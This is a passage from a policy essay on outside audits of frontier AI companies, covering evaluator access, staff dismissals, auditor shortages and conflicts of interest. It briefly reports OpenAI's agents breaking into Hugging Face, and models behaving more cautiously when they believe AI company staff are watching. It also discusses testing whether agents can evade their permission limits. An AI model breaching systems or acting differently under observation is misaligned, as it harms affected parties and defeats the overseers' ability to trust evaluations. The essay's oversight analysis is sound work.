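Amodei said in September that evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI said days later that they should have "editorial independence". However, two people familiar with the talks told Reuters that, as late as 5 October, both companies were seeking strict control over what evaluators published. One of them said that Anthropic's position had softened by 8 October. Anthropic replied that Reuters' description did not fit all of its discussions, and that evaluators it had worked with before controlled their own methods, conclusions and publications. OpenAI said it did not seek approval over the full text of reports and normally redacted only confidential information.

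The companies have real reasons to be cautious about giving outsiders access. An evaluator who works inside two rivals could carry secrets from one to the other, even by accident. Outsiders can also be hacked. In August, METR disclosed two security incidents from 2026. In one, attackers stole a key that gave access to public models, and in the other, attackers probed METR's publicly accessible systems. METR believes the attackers reached no sensitive information, but a team with employee-level access would be a more attractive target.

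Some of the proposed precautions would weaken the check, though. Reuters reported that one idea was to have company employees watch the evaluators work. This would discourage staff from speaking freely. Another was to stop evaluators embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. If that rule covered whole organisations, METR could not work inside both Anthropic and OpenAI. Each evaluator would then depend on a single company for its most important access, and could not use what it learned at one company to ask better questions at another.

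The information a company most wants to protect is often the evidence for a finding. For example, a frontier AI company might claim that no single employee can copy its models. A report that described which servers hold the weights would help a thief, so redacting that detail would be reasonable. But if the company also removed the number of administrators who can override the barriers to copying, readers could not judge whether the claim was true. METR's terms with Anthropic and Apollo's terms with OpenAI both let the evaluator tell readers that a redaction matters. That warning is useful, but readers still have to trust the evaluator about evidence they cannot see.

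Apollo also can't publish what it learns in conversation unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. Suppose an engineer told an assessor that several people shared one administrator password. If OpenAI refused to confirm this and the login records were outside the agreed scope, the assessor could report only that OpenAI had declined to confirm something, and how that limited its conclusions. The rule protects OpenAI from rumours and misunderstandings, which are a real risk when outsiders interview staff who know only part of a system, but it works well only if the assessor can see the relevant records.

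Interviews also depend on whether employees feel free to talk. Under Apollo's terms, if an employee whom OpenAI has not approved approaches the assessors, the assessors must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, so such an employee could not report a problem discreetly. METR had proposed in October that AI developers allow private interviews with staff.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

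About a week before 8 October, OpenAI dismissed three employees, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang, who all worked on safety. Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact for the outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack.

Korbak and Balesni both say that OpenAI cited their contact with evaluators when it dismissed them. Korbak wrote that OpenAI told him he was being dismissed for how he had communicated with METR, but that it gave no details and put nothing in writing, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he added. Balesni wrote, in a post quoted by KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), that OpenAI accused him in his exit call of speaking too much to outside safety organisations. He took this as an accusation that he had leaked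 intellectual property, which he denies.

Neither man believes this was the real reason. Korbak thinks OpenAI dismissed him because he had warned for months that it was losing the ability to monitor what its AI agents think. Balesni believes all three lost their jobs for putting safety ahead of the company's near-term interests. Wang did not attribute losing her job to her own contact with evaluators, but wrote that remaining employees would now be afraid to raise concerns or work closely with outsiders.

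OpenAI denies all of this. According to Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), it said an investigation had found that the three "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". It also said it agreed with the recommendations the three had made in a letter to its safety leadership, including that it continue to work with outside researchers.

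The two accounts might describe the same events. An employee could sincerely see a conversation with METR as part of his job while the company sincerely saw it as a leak. To judge who was right, readers would need to know what the employees shared and what the rules allowed, and OpenAI has published neither. It may have good reasons for withholding them, since employers rarely publish evidence about individual staff and a court case could follow.

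Whoever is right, the remaining employees don't know exactly what their colleagues did wrong, so their safest response is to tell evaluators less. A clear written rule on what staff may share would help. OpenAI's list of approved employees might partly serve this purpose, because people on it at least know they are allowed to talk. However, it also lets OpenAI see whom the evaluators heard from.

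Korbak and Balesni also feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals as an excuse to pull back from METR. So far it has not, and it signed an agreement with METR the following month, though on narrower terms than METR had proposed.

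## How many people are able to audit a frontier AI company?

Brundage and colleagues estimated in January 2026 that a few hundred people in the world work full time on outside checks of frontier AI. Far fewer could examine the systems that protect a company's model weights. The estimate is based on what the main organisations publish about themselves: 21–50 staff at METR, 15–20 at Apollo Research, and more than 100 technical staff at the UK AI Security Institute, which had £66 million a year. These figures add up to 136–170 people, or a little more because the British one is a minimum. The rest of the few hundred would have to come from smaller groups such as Transluce and SecureBio and from the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The estimate includes no number for the American centre, which had substantially fewer resources than the British institute.

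Later figures for METR fall in the middle of that range. The Indian Express' *How do you measure an AI boom?* described it in April 2026 as a 30-person nonprofit, and Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?* gave about 35 employees, citing Business Insider. In late November, METR's website listed 25 technical and seven operations staff, besides its leaders and policy team. Its chief executive, Beth Barnes, told Business Insider that METR was struggling to hire enough researchers although it had raised plenty of money.

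The headline figure overstates how many people an AI company could hire as auditors, because a third or more of those counted work for the British government, which runs its own tests. But it also leaves out people who do similar work inside the companies. Mint's *Do AI companies care about safety as much as they claim to?* reports that Glass.ai, a business intelligence firm, searched LinkedIn profiles and other public sources and found 373 people working full time on safety at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, which together employ more than 11,000 people. The first three companies called the figure too low but gave no other. Even if the true number is twice as high, auditors would have few insiders to recruit, and each would bring a conflict of interest.

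### Five skills

Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, told Krywko in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that an audit team needs a counterpart for every job on the team that built the model, because a job without one can't be audited. Taken literally, his rule would require a very large team. A more modest version would cover five skills that auditors would need to check that no single employee can copy or secretly alter a model.

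- Testing models. The tester has to draw out what a model can do and notice when a test has misled them. Transluce found in August 2026 that models behave slightly differently depending on whom they think they are talking to, and that their answers tend to be more cautious with staff of AI companies. An embedded evaluator who logs in with an employee's account might therefore see a more careful model than the public does.
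- Securing large computing clusters. A frontier model trains on thousands of chips that share storage and fast network links, and engineers copy checkpoints between machines all day. Someone has to know every route by which a copy could leave.
- Access management. This specialist works out who can actually do what, as opposed to what the policy allows, including through group memberships, service accounts and emergency overrides.
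- Training pipelines. The auditor has to follow the data and the training code from raw files to finished weights.
- Audit method. This covers how to choose a sample, how much evidence is enough, how to record it so that another auditor could follow the reasoning, and how to word a conclusion that the evidence supports.

AI agents have made access controls harder to audit. An agent often runs with the permissions of the employee who started it, so a barrier that stops a person may not stop software acting for that person. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) recommends that embedded evaluators examine the limits companies place on their internal agents, test whether agents can get round them, and later extend this work to the protection of model weights.

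These skills are learned in different places, so few people combine them. Model testers mostly come from machine-learning research. METR reported in its *June 2026 progress report* (2026) that it had recruited from leading PhD programmes and given full-time jobs to some of its infrastructure contractors. Specialists in access management usually learn the trade at banks, cloud providers and other large organisations. Accountants learn audit method over the years they spend qualifying. Hardly anyone outside the AI companies has worked on a frontier training run.

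Estimates of how many people have the necessary technical expertise vary widely with the definition. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a proposed treaty with commentary, puts the number of researchers at the top AI companies at about 5,000. It also cites David Luan, then head of Amazon's AGI research lab, who estimated that he would trust fewer than 150 people with a giant computing budget to develop a frontier model. An auditor needs to understand a training run well enough to see where someone could tamper with it. That takes less expertise than Luan had in mind, so the number of people who could do it probably lies between the two figures. Nearly all of them already work at the companies they would audit.

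Frontier AI companies also pay people with the skills to audit them very well. The nonprofit METR has advertised salaries of up to $503,000, according to Business Standard, and calls its base salaries "competitive with top AI labs". A nonprofit can match base salaries, but much of the pay at the companies comes as shares. The Wall Street Journal reported in December 2025 that OpenAI's stock awards averaged about $1.5 million per employee. An auditor cannot offer its staff shares in the company they audit without destroying their independence. Someone who leaves an AI company to audit others may therefore give up more than half their income. Those who do so tend to have strong views about AI risk, which the companies may then hold against them.

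### An estimate of the work

The amount of work depends on how many companies there are and how thorough the audits should be. Suppose there are eight frontier AI companies: the seven whose safety policies Brundage and colleagues compared, and one more. Suppose each has four assessments a year, perhaps on different subjects, and that each assessment takes six people four months. That is the size and length of the project described in Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), its work at OpenAI. Then:

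8 companies × 4 assessments × 6 people × 4 months = 768 person-months a year

768 ÷ 12 = 64 full-time people

A programme of 64 people looks affordable. If each person cost $600,000 a year including overheads, it would cost about $38 million a year, and donors committed nearly twice that to METR alone in six months. The headcount is also well below a few hundred.

If training, holidays, research and gaps between projects take a quarter of everyone's time, the number needed rises to 85. If the pool is 300 people and 100 of them work for the British government, the programme would need more than two-fifths of the remaining 200, many of whom already have other projects.

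The more serious difficulty appears when the team is divided by skill. The table assumes that each team has two model testers and one person for each other skill.

| Skill | People on each team | Full-time people needed | If a quarter of their time goes elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing models | 2 | 21.3 | 28.4 |
| Securing clusters | 1 | 10.7 | 14.2 |
| Access management | 1 | 10.7 | 14.2 |
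| Training pipelines | 1 | 10.7 | 14.2 |
| Audit method | 1 | 10.7 | 14.2 |
| Total | 6 | 64 | 85.3 |

It should be possible to find 28 model testers, because most existing evaluators test models, but there may not be 14 people who can take responsibility for reviewing a large training cluster. If one in 20 of the 200 people outside government could do it, there would be 10. That proportion is a guess, but there would be too few at any proportion below about 7%. A rule barring people who had recently left AI companies would reduce the number further, because it would mainly affect people who can do this work.

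The calculation is too pessimistic if ordinary cloud-security engineers can learn the work quickly. There are many thousands of them, and most questions about who can copy a file are the same at a bank as at an AI company. It is unclear how much of a frontier cluster is unusual. If a good engineer could learn the unusual parts in three months alongside someone experienced, ten specialists could train the others needed within a year. If learning them takes years of work on a frontier training run, outsiders will depend on former employees for a long time.

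In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs argues that six people cannot audit a frontier AI company and would spend most of their capacity keeping up with internal documents. In his experience of auditing large environments, two auditors make real findings in the areas they have time to reach, and "the rest is sampling error dressed up as assurance". Suzu Labs sells security work, so it has an interest in the answer, but METR's recent work supports him. According to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic on one question, how much AI is speeding up the company's research. That is about 10 person-months, and the assumed assessment has only 24 for all its questions.

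Charnock and colleagues recommend continuous assessment, which would require fewer people than four long assessments a year if the teams stayed the same size. Teams of six at eight companies would require 48 people. Teams of 12 would require 96, and demand for each type of specialist would also rise unless all the extra places went to model testers.

### Three investigators at OpenAI

In August 2026 METR and Redwood Research published their investigation of the incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Two people from METR and one from Redwood did the work. OpenAI first gave them two days on site, then invited them back twice, for six days in total, Mother Jones reported. That gave them 18 working days there between them, while a team of six would have about 500 in four months. The investigators presumably did much of their work elsewhere, so this comparison exaggerates the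 difference, but being on site let them question staff and follow up surprises immediately.

The three investigators had far more material than they could read. They wrote that they "had to heavily delegate our analysis to AI agents", which they said have "significantly worse judgment and reliability than human researchers". One of them, Ryan Greenblatt, later wrote that the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident, hard to understand or missing key details. Readers of the report therefore have to trust that the investigators caught the mistakes that mattered, even though they lacked the time to read everything.

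More investigators would have helped with reading and with checking the agents' summaries, where the constraint was a shortage of people. But according to Charnock and colleagues, the investigators could not query the model involved or look directly at data from the relevant infrastructure. OpenAI controlled that access, so a team of 30 would have met the same limits.

Evaluators are also short of time on other projects. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, note that Apollo Research and the UK AI Security Institute each had less than a week to evaluate Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. They also point out that outside checks take up the time of the company's own staff, who have to set up secure access, answer questions and supervise visitors, and that the people who know how to do this may be busy. A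 company racing to release a model will not want to lend its best infrastructure engineer to an auditor for a month. Audits are therefore limited by the number of competent people at both the auditor and the company.

METR's commitments show how few auditors are available. In November it had six people embedded at Anthropic, about a quarter of the technical staff listed on its website, and had agreed to two assessments at OpenAI. It also tests new models before their release and advises the European AI Office. Apollo's team of six at OpenAI would be 30% to 40% of Apollo's staff if Apollo is still the size it was in January. A second client asking for the same service at the same time would probably have to wait.

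Hiring within the field does little to ease the shortage of auditors. For example, Greenblatt, who worked for years at Redwood, now appears on METR's list of technical staff. The move made METR better able to audit but didn't increase the total number of auditors.

### Few clients and large shares

Scarcity also makes it hard for a specialist auditor to stay within accounting codes' limits on income from one client. The international ethics code sets the limit at 15% of the firm's fees for listed companies and other public interest entities. If a client exceeds it two years running, an outside accountant has to review the audit, and after five years the firm normally has to resign. The British standard is stricter and generally requires a firm to give up a listed client that regularly provides more than 10% of its income.

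An auditor with four equal clients and no other income gets 25% of its income from each. It would need seven clients to fall below 15%, and ten to reach 10%. Since there are eight frontier AI companies, an auditor that worked only for them could not meet the 10% limit. It could meet the 15% limit by auditing at least seven of them, but that would leave too few for a second auditor of the same kind to meet it.

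The alternative is income from other work. The table shows how much of its revenue an auditor would have to earn elsewhere.

| Equal frontier AI clients | Share from each with no other income | Other income needed to meet 15% | Other income needed to meet 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 70% of revenue | 80% of revenue |
| 4 | 25% | 40% of revenue | 60% of revenue |
| 8 | 12.5% | None | 20% of revenue |

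Suppose two firms divide the eight companies between them and each puts 32 of the 64 people on the work. If other work earns the same amount per person, each firm would need about 21 more people to meet the 15% limit, or 48 more to meet the 10% limit. The independence rule would therefore raise the total across both firms from 64 people to about 107 or 160. How much this matters depends on the other work, since routine security reviews for hospitals, for example, could bring in the income without using any specialists in training clusters.

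Large professional firms meet these limits because even a $10 million contract is a tiny part of their revenue. They also have many people trained in access management and audit method, but they would still have to hire the same few cluster and training specialists as everyone else. Meeting the limits does not guarantee independence, since Enron's share of Andersen's fees was far below 10%. A nonprofit that takes no fees is unaffected by the limits, but its dependence on each company for access is just as concentrated.

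### Ways to add auditors

Consortia would make better use of the existing experts, and no other measure would reduce the shortage by so much so quickly. Brundage and colleagues suggest that professional services firms join with specialist evaluators, under a lead auditor responsible for the whole result. In an audit of internal access controls, an accounting firm could supply the method and the access specialists while an evaluator traced the training pipeline. If each assessment then needed a cluster specialist for one month instead of four, the number of cluster specialists needed would fall from 10.7 to 2.7.

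Sharing so few specialists has drawbacks. Three people who review the clusters of eight rivals would know more about the industry's defences than anyone else, and a thief or a foreign intelligence service would know whom to target. Some risks can also go unexamined because no firm is clearly responsible for them. Brundage and colleagues worry in particular about the gap between ordinary security work, such as preventing theft, and AI-specific threats, such as poisoned training data. They want the lead auditor to see the security findings even when the company has ordered that work separately.

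Universities have a much larger pool of people. Brundage and colleagues propose extra training for graduate students, postdoctoral researchers and professors, who already have many of the technical skills and might welcome the income. METR's recruitment from PhD programmes suggests that this works for model testing. It would help less with auditing computing clusters, since few academics have used one of the relevant size. Students who hope to work at an AI company also have a reason to avoid criticising it.

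Secondments could supply the skills that universities lack. A bank or a government security agency might lend an access specialist to an auditor for six months and get back someone who understands AI systems. The big cloud providers are the obvious lenders for cluster work, but Google, Microsoft and Amazon build their own models and rent computing to other AI companies, so their engineers would be inspecting a competitor or a customer. Vetting and a cooling-off period would reduce that conflict but also make the posting less attractive.

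AI-assisted review would add the most capacity if it were reliable. The OpenAI investigation gives reason for caution about using it on open-ended questions, such as why an agent acted as it did. It should do better on narrow questions, such as whether any account in a list of 50,000 can both approve and use a permission, because a person can check each answer against the record. The auditor would also have to avoid relying on a model supplied by the company under audit.

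Sampling can measure how often the AI reviewer misses something. Suppose it marks 100,000 log entries as harmless, and people re-read 300 of them at random and find no mistakes. They can then be about 95% confident that the error rate is below 3 ÷ 300, or 1%. That may be good enough for judging whether staff usually follow a policy. But up to 1,000 bad entries could remain, and a single entry showing an employee copying a model alone would disprove the claim that no employee can do so. AI review can find a counterexample to such a claim, but finding none is only weak evidence that the claim is true.

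Accreditation would show buyers which auditors are competent. Brundage and colleagues recommend a programme with a basic tier in AI systems, audit method and ethics, and further endorsements in fields such as information security and alignment. People without accreditation could still do limited technical work under supervision, and so gain the experience to qualify. Accreditation may also draw people into the field by giving security engineers, for example, a recognised qualification to work towards. But it does not create skill by itself, and if governments make it compulsory too early, it can reduce the number of auditors.

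### What happened to Europe's device certifiers

Europe has had a shortage of auditors for medical devices. National governments designate private organisations, known as notified bodies, to certify the riskier devices before manufacturers may sell them. After scandals over faulty implants, the EU adopted a stricter regulation in 2017 and made every notified body apply for designation again. Some did not apply, and governments approved the others slowly.

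Manufacturers originally had until May 2024 at the latest to replace their old certificates. By October 2022 they had made about 8,100 applications and notified bodies had issued about 2,000 new certificates, while more than 20,000 old ones were still due to lapse. In March 2023 the EU moved the deadline to the end of 2027 for higher-risk devices and the end of 2028 for the rest. It postponed the equivalent rules for diagnostic tests twice, and their last deadline is now the end of 2029. Many manufacturers also contributed to the delays by applying late or sending incomplete files.

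In AI, eight companies would need auditing instead of thousands. But in both cases the law demanded competent examiners before enough of them existed, which leaves a regulator with only bad choices. It can postpone the requirement, as the EU did, accept weaker examiners, or stop companies from selling products until an examiner is free. Governments will be reluctant to hold up a large AI company over a shortage of a dozen specialists, so postponement or weaker audits are more likely. Postponement would also leave a bigger gap in AI, because the old medical devices had certificates under the previous law, while most frontier AI companies have never had an outside audit of the controls around their model weights.

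Brundage and colleagues want AI companies, donors, investors and insurers to pay for public reports, at least every quarter, on how much audit capacity exists and how fast it is growing. They warn that asking for more auditing than the field can supply encourages auditors to cut corners. A count by skill would be more useful to legislators than a total. If it showed 300 evaluators and eight people who could review a training cluster, a law could immediately require model tests from every company and phase in the cluster reviews as more reviewers qualified.

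## What happens when people move between auditors and the companies they audit?

Because most people who could audit a frontier AI company learned their skills at one, auditors hire from the companies, and the companies hire from auditors. Suppose an auditor is checking the claim that no single employee can copy a model. Staff moves could spoil the check in several ways:

- Hope of a job. An auditor who would like to work at the company may describe a weak control too kindly. This happens before the move, when outsiders can't see it.
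- Loyalty. An auditor who used to work there may accept a former colleague's word about who holds the administrator passwords.
- Shares. A former employee who kept shares loses money if a harsh report lowers their price.
- Inside knowledge. Someone who leaves the auditor for the company knows which accounts the auditor tests and which it skips.
- Shared outlook. Auditors and engineers who trained together may worry about the same risks and miss the same gap, although nobody gains by it.

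### Capture

An overseer is captured when it serves the interests of those it oversees. In the classic account of capture, *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971), the economist George Stigler argued that industries seek out regulation and generally get rules designed for their benefit. A bad rule costs each member of the public so little that few people fight it, while each company gains enough to reward helpful politicians with votes and money. One of his examples was the weight limits that American states set for trucks in the early 1930s. States tended to allow heavier trucks where farmers owned many of them and where trucks competed less with railways.

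Daniel Carpenter and David Moss argue in *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2013) that people diagnose capture too easily. They define capture as regulation that repeatedly favours an industry over the public interest because of the industry's own intent and action. They distinguish strong capture, which leaves the public worse off than it would be without the regulation, from weak capture, which makes regulation less useful but still worth having. Under their definition, a list of evaluators who used to work at AI companies does not prove capture. A critic would also have to show that conclusions moved in a company's favour and that the company helped cause this.

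Capture through ideas is harder to fit into that definition, because the industry need not intend it. In the same book, the law professor James Kwak describes how regulators can adopt an industry's worldview because they identify with its people, admire them and belong to the same networks.

AI companies have a good deal of influence over the ideas behind AI auditing. Abdu and Jacobs point out in *AI Evaluation and the Standards Metaphor* that the companies play a key role in designing and marketing the evaluations that policymakers treat as neutral measurements. Auditors also influence the companies. METR developed an early version of the approach in which a company strengthens its safeguards as its models reach measured levels of capability, and many AI companies have since adopted policies based on it. When METR reviews whether Anthropic has crossed one of its thresholds, it is using a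 framework it helped invent. METR is well qualified for that review, but it may be slow to ask whether capability thresholds are a good way to manage risk.

### What studies of staff moves have found

The Sarbanes-Oxley Act made some auditors wait a year before joining a client. Krishnagopal Menon and David Williams tested the concern behind that rule in *Former Audit Partners and Abnormal Accruals* (2004), using data from before the Act. Companies with an officer or director who had been a partner at their audit firm reported larger abnormal (also called discretionary) accruals than other companies. They were also more likely to just meet or beat analysts' forecasts.

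This result could have three causes. The auditors may have been lenient with a former colleague. The former partner may have known which estimates the auditors would question. Or companies that wanted to manage their profits may have been more likely to hire a former partner. The study can't fully separate these explanations. A waiting period would help with the first two only if loyalty and knowledge fade with time.

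Jess Cornaggia, Kimberly Cornaggia and Han Xia came closer to isolating the effect of hoping for a job in *Revolving Doors on Wall Street* (2016). They studied credit analysts who left a rating agency to work for a company they had rated. They compared each analyst's ratings of the future employer with another agency's ratings of the same company, both well before the move and as it approached. Before leaving, the analysts rated their future employers more favorably than the other agency's ratings would predict. They did not inflate their ratings of other companies, so general optimism cannot explain the result. Market prices also indicated that the inflated ratings were less informative about the companies' credit quality.

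Lawyers at the SEC seem to respond differently. Ed deHaan, Simi Kedia, Kevin Koh and Shivaram Rajgopal traced the careers of 336 SEC lawyers who worked on 284 civil cases about misleading accounts between 1990 and 2007. In *The Revolving Door and the SEC's Enforcement Outcomes* (2015), they measured how tough each case was by the share of investors' losses that the SEC recovered, whether criminal proceedings followed and whether the SEC named the chief executive as a defendant. The results mostly supported the idea that lawyers who hope to move to private practice enforce the law harder, to build and show their skill. Part of this pattern could also arise without any change in effort, if better lawyers win more and get more job offers.

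The two studies probably found different results because the employers were different. A law firm that defends companies against the SEC wants a lawyer who knows how to win such cases, and tough enforcement brings it more clients. A company that hires the credit analyst who rated it has already benefited from the analyst's leniency.

AI evaluators resemble the credit analysts more closely, because their most likely future employers are the companies they assess. But an AI company's safety team has a reason to hire a tester who found a flaw its own staff had missed. A harsh finding might improve an evaluator's job prospects if delivered privately but harm them if published just before a product launch. Nobody has yet measured this for AI evaluators. If it is true, evaluators would be lenient mainly in what they publish, where outsiders most need them to be blunt.

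### The KPMG leak

KPMG had done badly in PCAOB inspections and hired people from the PCAOB to help it improve. One of them, Brian Sweet, joined as a partner in 2015. Before leaving the PCAOB, he copied confidential files, including plans showing which KPMG audits it would inspect that year. His new colleagues began asking him about the plans almost as soon as he arrived.

Cynthia Holder, another PCAOB inspector, passed him information while seeking a job at KPMG, and she joined the firm a few months later. Jeffrey Wada stayed at the PCAOB and supplied the inspection lists for the next two years. He had missed a promotion and also hoped KPMG would hire him. With advance notice, KPMG staff could review the audits on the list and improve the files before the inspectors came.

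A KPMG partner reported the leak in February 2017. KPMG then told the authorities and dismissed six people, including the head of its American audit practice. In 2019 it paid the SEC $50 million to settle charges over the leak and staff cheating on internal training exams. Prosecutors won convictions against individuals, but these were thrown out after an appeals court held in another case that a government agency's confidential plans of this kind are not property under the fraud laws.

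The PCAOB's ethics rules already forbade staff to disclose its plans, so another written prohibition would probably not have stopped Sweet. The plans were also still useful after he left because the PCAOB did not change them.

AI evaluators have similar secrets. A company that learned the questions in an evaluator's private test could train a model to answer them. If it learned that the evaluator picks accounts from the staff directory when checking access controls, it would know that service accounts used by software would never be checked. An evaluator could reduce the damage by writing new test questions and changing how it picks accounts whenever someone leaves for a company it assesses. This takes a few weeks of work and doesn't restrict anyone's career.

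### Recent moves between AI companies and their evaluators

In November 2026 METR published the results of 11 weeks of work on how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, which was then preparing to go public. According to *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, a critical essay by the researcher Joe Bak-Coleman (2026), METR disclosed that one of its evaluators had been in talks with Anthropic about a job. METR also answered "No" to a checklist question about whether any evaluator worked for Anthropic while evaluating the company. That answer was accurate because the checklist, from the voluntary standard AEF-1, covers only simultaneous employment.

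METR's published conclusions were not obviously lenient toward Anthropic. METR found that Anthropic's public risk report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from its July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

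A company about to sell shares would not welcome that criticism. But METR also estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, which might well please investors. The findings are therefore weaker evidence of METR's toughness than they first appear.

Readers also have to take much of the assessment on trust. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, though METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that this makes METR's work harder to check, but defended the redactions on the grounds that the details were commercially sensitive and could show others how to speed up. Job talks are a bigger problem when readers have to rely on the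 evaluators' judgement than when anyone can check the report.

METR has a sensible test for such cases, quoted in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026): staff should write down the full details of any conflict and ask whether a reasonable outsider who read them would have "materially less trust in the assessment". The answer is probably yes if the evaluator in job talks helped to judge the evidence or draft the conclusions. An American accounting firm would take someone off an audit once they began negotiating for a job with the client. METR deserves credit for disclosing the talks, which its critics would not otherwise have known about, but readers can't tell from a disclosure how much to discount a report.

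People have also moved from the companies to the evaluators. The economist Tom Cunningham left OpenAI for METR and was then credited in METR's *Frontier Risk Report* of May 2026, which covered OpenAI among others. Bak-Coleman notes that the report's checklist does not mention Cunningham's earlier job. Luke Hewitt consulted for OpenAI on the risk of AI persuading people, and OpenAI lists him as a contributor to its published safety document for GPT-4o. He later co-wrote a report by the evaluator Transluce that assessed how GPT-4o and other models behave in conversations about mental health.

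Neither case shows that anyone distorted a finding. Former employees can also be biased against a company, especially if they left on bad terms. If METR hired one of the safety researchers whom OpenAI dismissed in October, OpenAI could reasonably object to that person assessing the company. A rule requiring disclosure of past jobs would help readers whether the bias was for or against the company, and following it would take almost no effort. The scientific journal PNAS asks authors to disclose competing interests from the previous 48 months.

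One of the lead outside investigators of the Hugging Face incident is married to Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that Christiano later joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation. A METR spokesperson said he joined after the investigation ended. METR published its findings on 26 August, and Axios reported the appointment on 9 September.

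The reply is sound but incomplete. The accounting profession's ethics code bars people from an audit if their spouse is a director of the client or was one during the period under review, and going by the public dates, Christiano was not. But boards usually talk to candidates before appointing them, so those talks could have overlapped with the investigation, though there is no public evidence that they did. The date OpenAI first approached Christiano would answer the question better than the date he joined. Under the accountants' rule, the investigator could not take part in any new assessment of OpenAI while Christiano remains on the board.

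### The charge of a closed circle

Bak-Coleman and other critics object to the evaluators as a group, as well as to particular people, because of their ties to effective altruism. Members of this movement try to work out how to do the most good with their money and careers, and many of them rank AI among the gravest risks to humanity. According to Bak-Coleman, billionaires invest in AI companies and also fund charities, the charities set up evaluators, and staff move freely among all of them. Curi reports that some White House officials and AI executives also think the existing evaluators are too close to the leading companies, and critics have singled out people at METR for their ties to the movement.

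Bak-Coleman examined the twelve member organisations of the AI Evaluator Forum, the group behind the open letter on embedded evaluators. A METR board member and former chief operating officer was a founding adviser to Transluce. The head of another member, Guidelight, had worked at OpenAI, at a charity that funds AI safety work and at a research centre with funding from the movement. Bak-Coleman acknowledges that some members, such as the Center for Democracy and Technology, don't fit the pattern. He asks readers how they would feel if the companies were BP and Shell and the same donors had paid for the body that inspected them.

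In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) focuses on personal ties and argues that many METR staff would have to recuse themselves if they were accountants, who normally could not audit someone they had lived with or dated. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges also points to Holden Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei. Karnofsky once ran the grant-maker now called Coefficient Giving, which, under its old name, funded the research organisation that METR later split from.

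Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, acknowledged in a summary of its conflict-of-interest policy that many of its team members had close personal ties to organisations and communities that benefited from its grants.

The financial links are weaker. Coefficient Giving's main donors, Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, invested in Anthropic. In September the blogger Kevin Bass alleged that their shares paid for METR's favourable reviews. Protos had not checked the claim, but its article *Viral report alleges Anthropic’s AI safety watchdog conflicted* put the couple's donated stake at up to 0.8% of Anthropic, which would be worth more than $7 billion at the company's May valuation. Moskovitz replied that the shares are entirely in their foundation and bring him no personal benefit. Alexander Berger, who runs Coefficient Giving, said his organisation had not received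 them.

METR's list of supporters doesn't include Coefficient Giving or the couple's foundation, though it ends with "many others". Gyges found one indirect grant of $10 million, which reached METR through a programme at the research organisation RAND that Coefficient Giving had funded. He suspects the money was meant for METR but concedes he can't prove it. METR has a more direct link to an Anthropic investor through the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which it does list. Most of the fund's money comes from Jaan Tallinn, an early Skype engineer who led Anthropic's first large funding round in 2021.

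A donor's shares would bias a report only if the donor cared more about the share price than the findings, and the evaluators knew this and adjusted their conclusions. Moskovitz's reply doesn't quite settle the matter, because a foundation can give away more if its shares rise in value. Still, the money probably affects the appearance of independence more than any particular conclusion. The friendships are a bigger concern, because an evaluator may never meet a donor but may share a kitchen with someone whose work they have just criticised.

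Some critics imply that evaluators exaggerate the dangers of AI, and others that they go easy on Anthropic. Both could be right, because an evaluator who shares Anthropic's fears might be too alarmed about AI in general and too forgiving of the company that seems to take those fears seriously. OpenAI could then fairly complain that METR judged it more severely. Someone could test for this bias by giving evaluators two companies' evidence with the names removed, though experts would probably recognise the companies from the details.

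The companies and safety officials reply that AI research has always been a small, close-knit field, and that people from frontier AI companies are well suited to judge what models can do. The scarcity of specialists supports using these people's knowledge, but it doesn't follow that they should decide what to conclude about their friends' work. The alternatives also have drawbacks. The defence contractor Booz Allen evaluates AI for clients and so has an incentive to please them. Elon Musk has suggested that American and Chinese AI companies review one another's models. Rivals would have the expertise and no wish to be lenient, but they would also have a strong incentive to copy what they saw.

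### Cooling-off periods

A cooling-off period for people who move from a company to its auditor reduces their loyalty to the company and gives them time to sell their shares in it. How burdensome it is depends mainly on whether it covers only the former employer or also its rivals. The American Heart Association and the American College of Cardiology, which write medical guidelines together, count a panel member's tie to a company as relevant if the company makes a competing product. According to Bak-Coleman, a member with such a tie can join the discussion but can't vote on the recommendations the tie affects.

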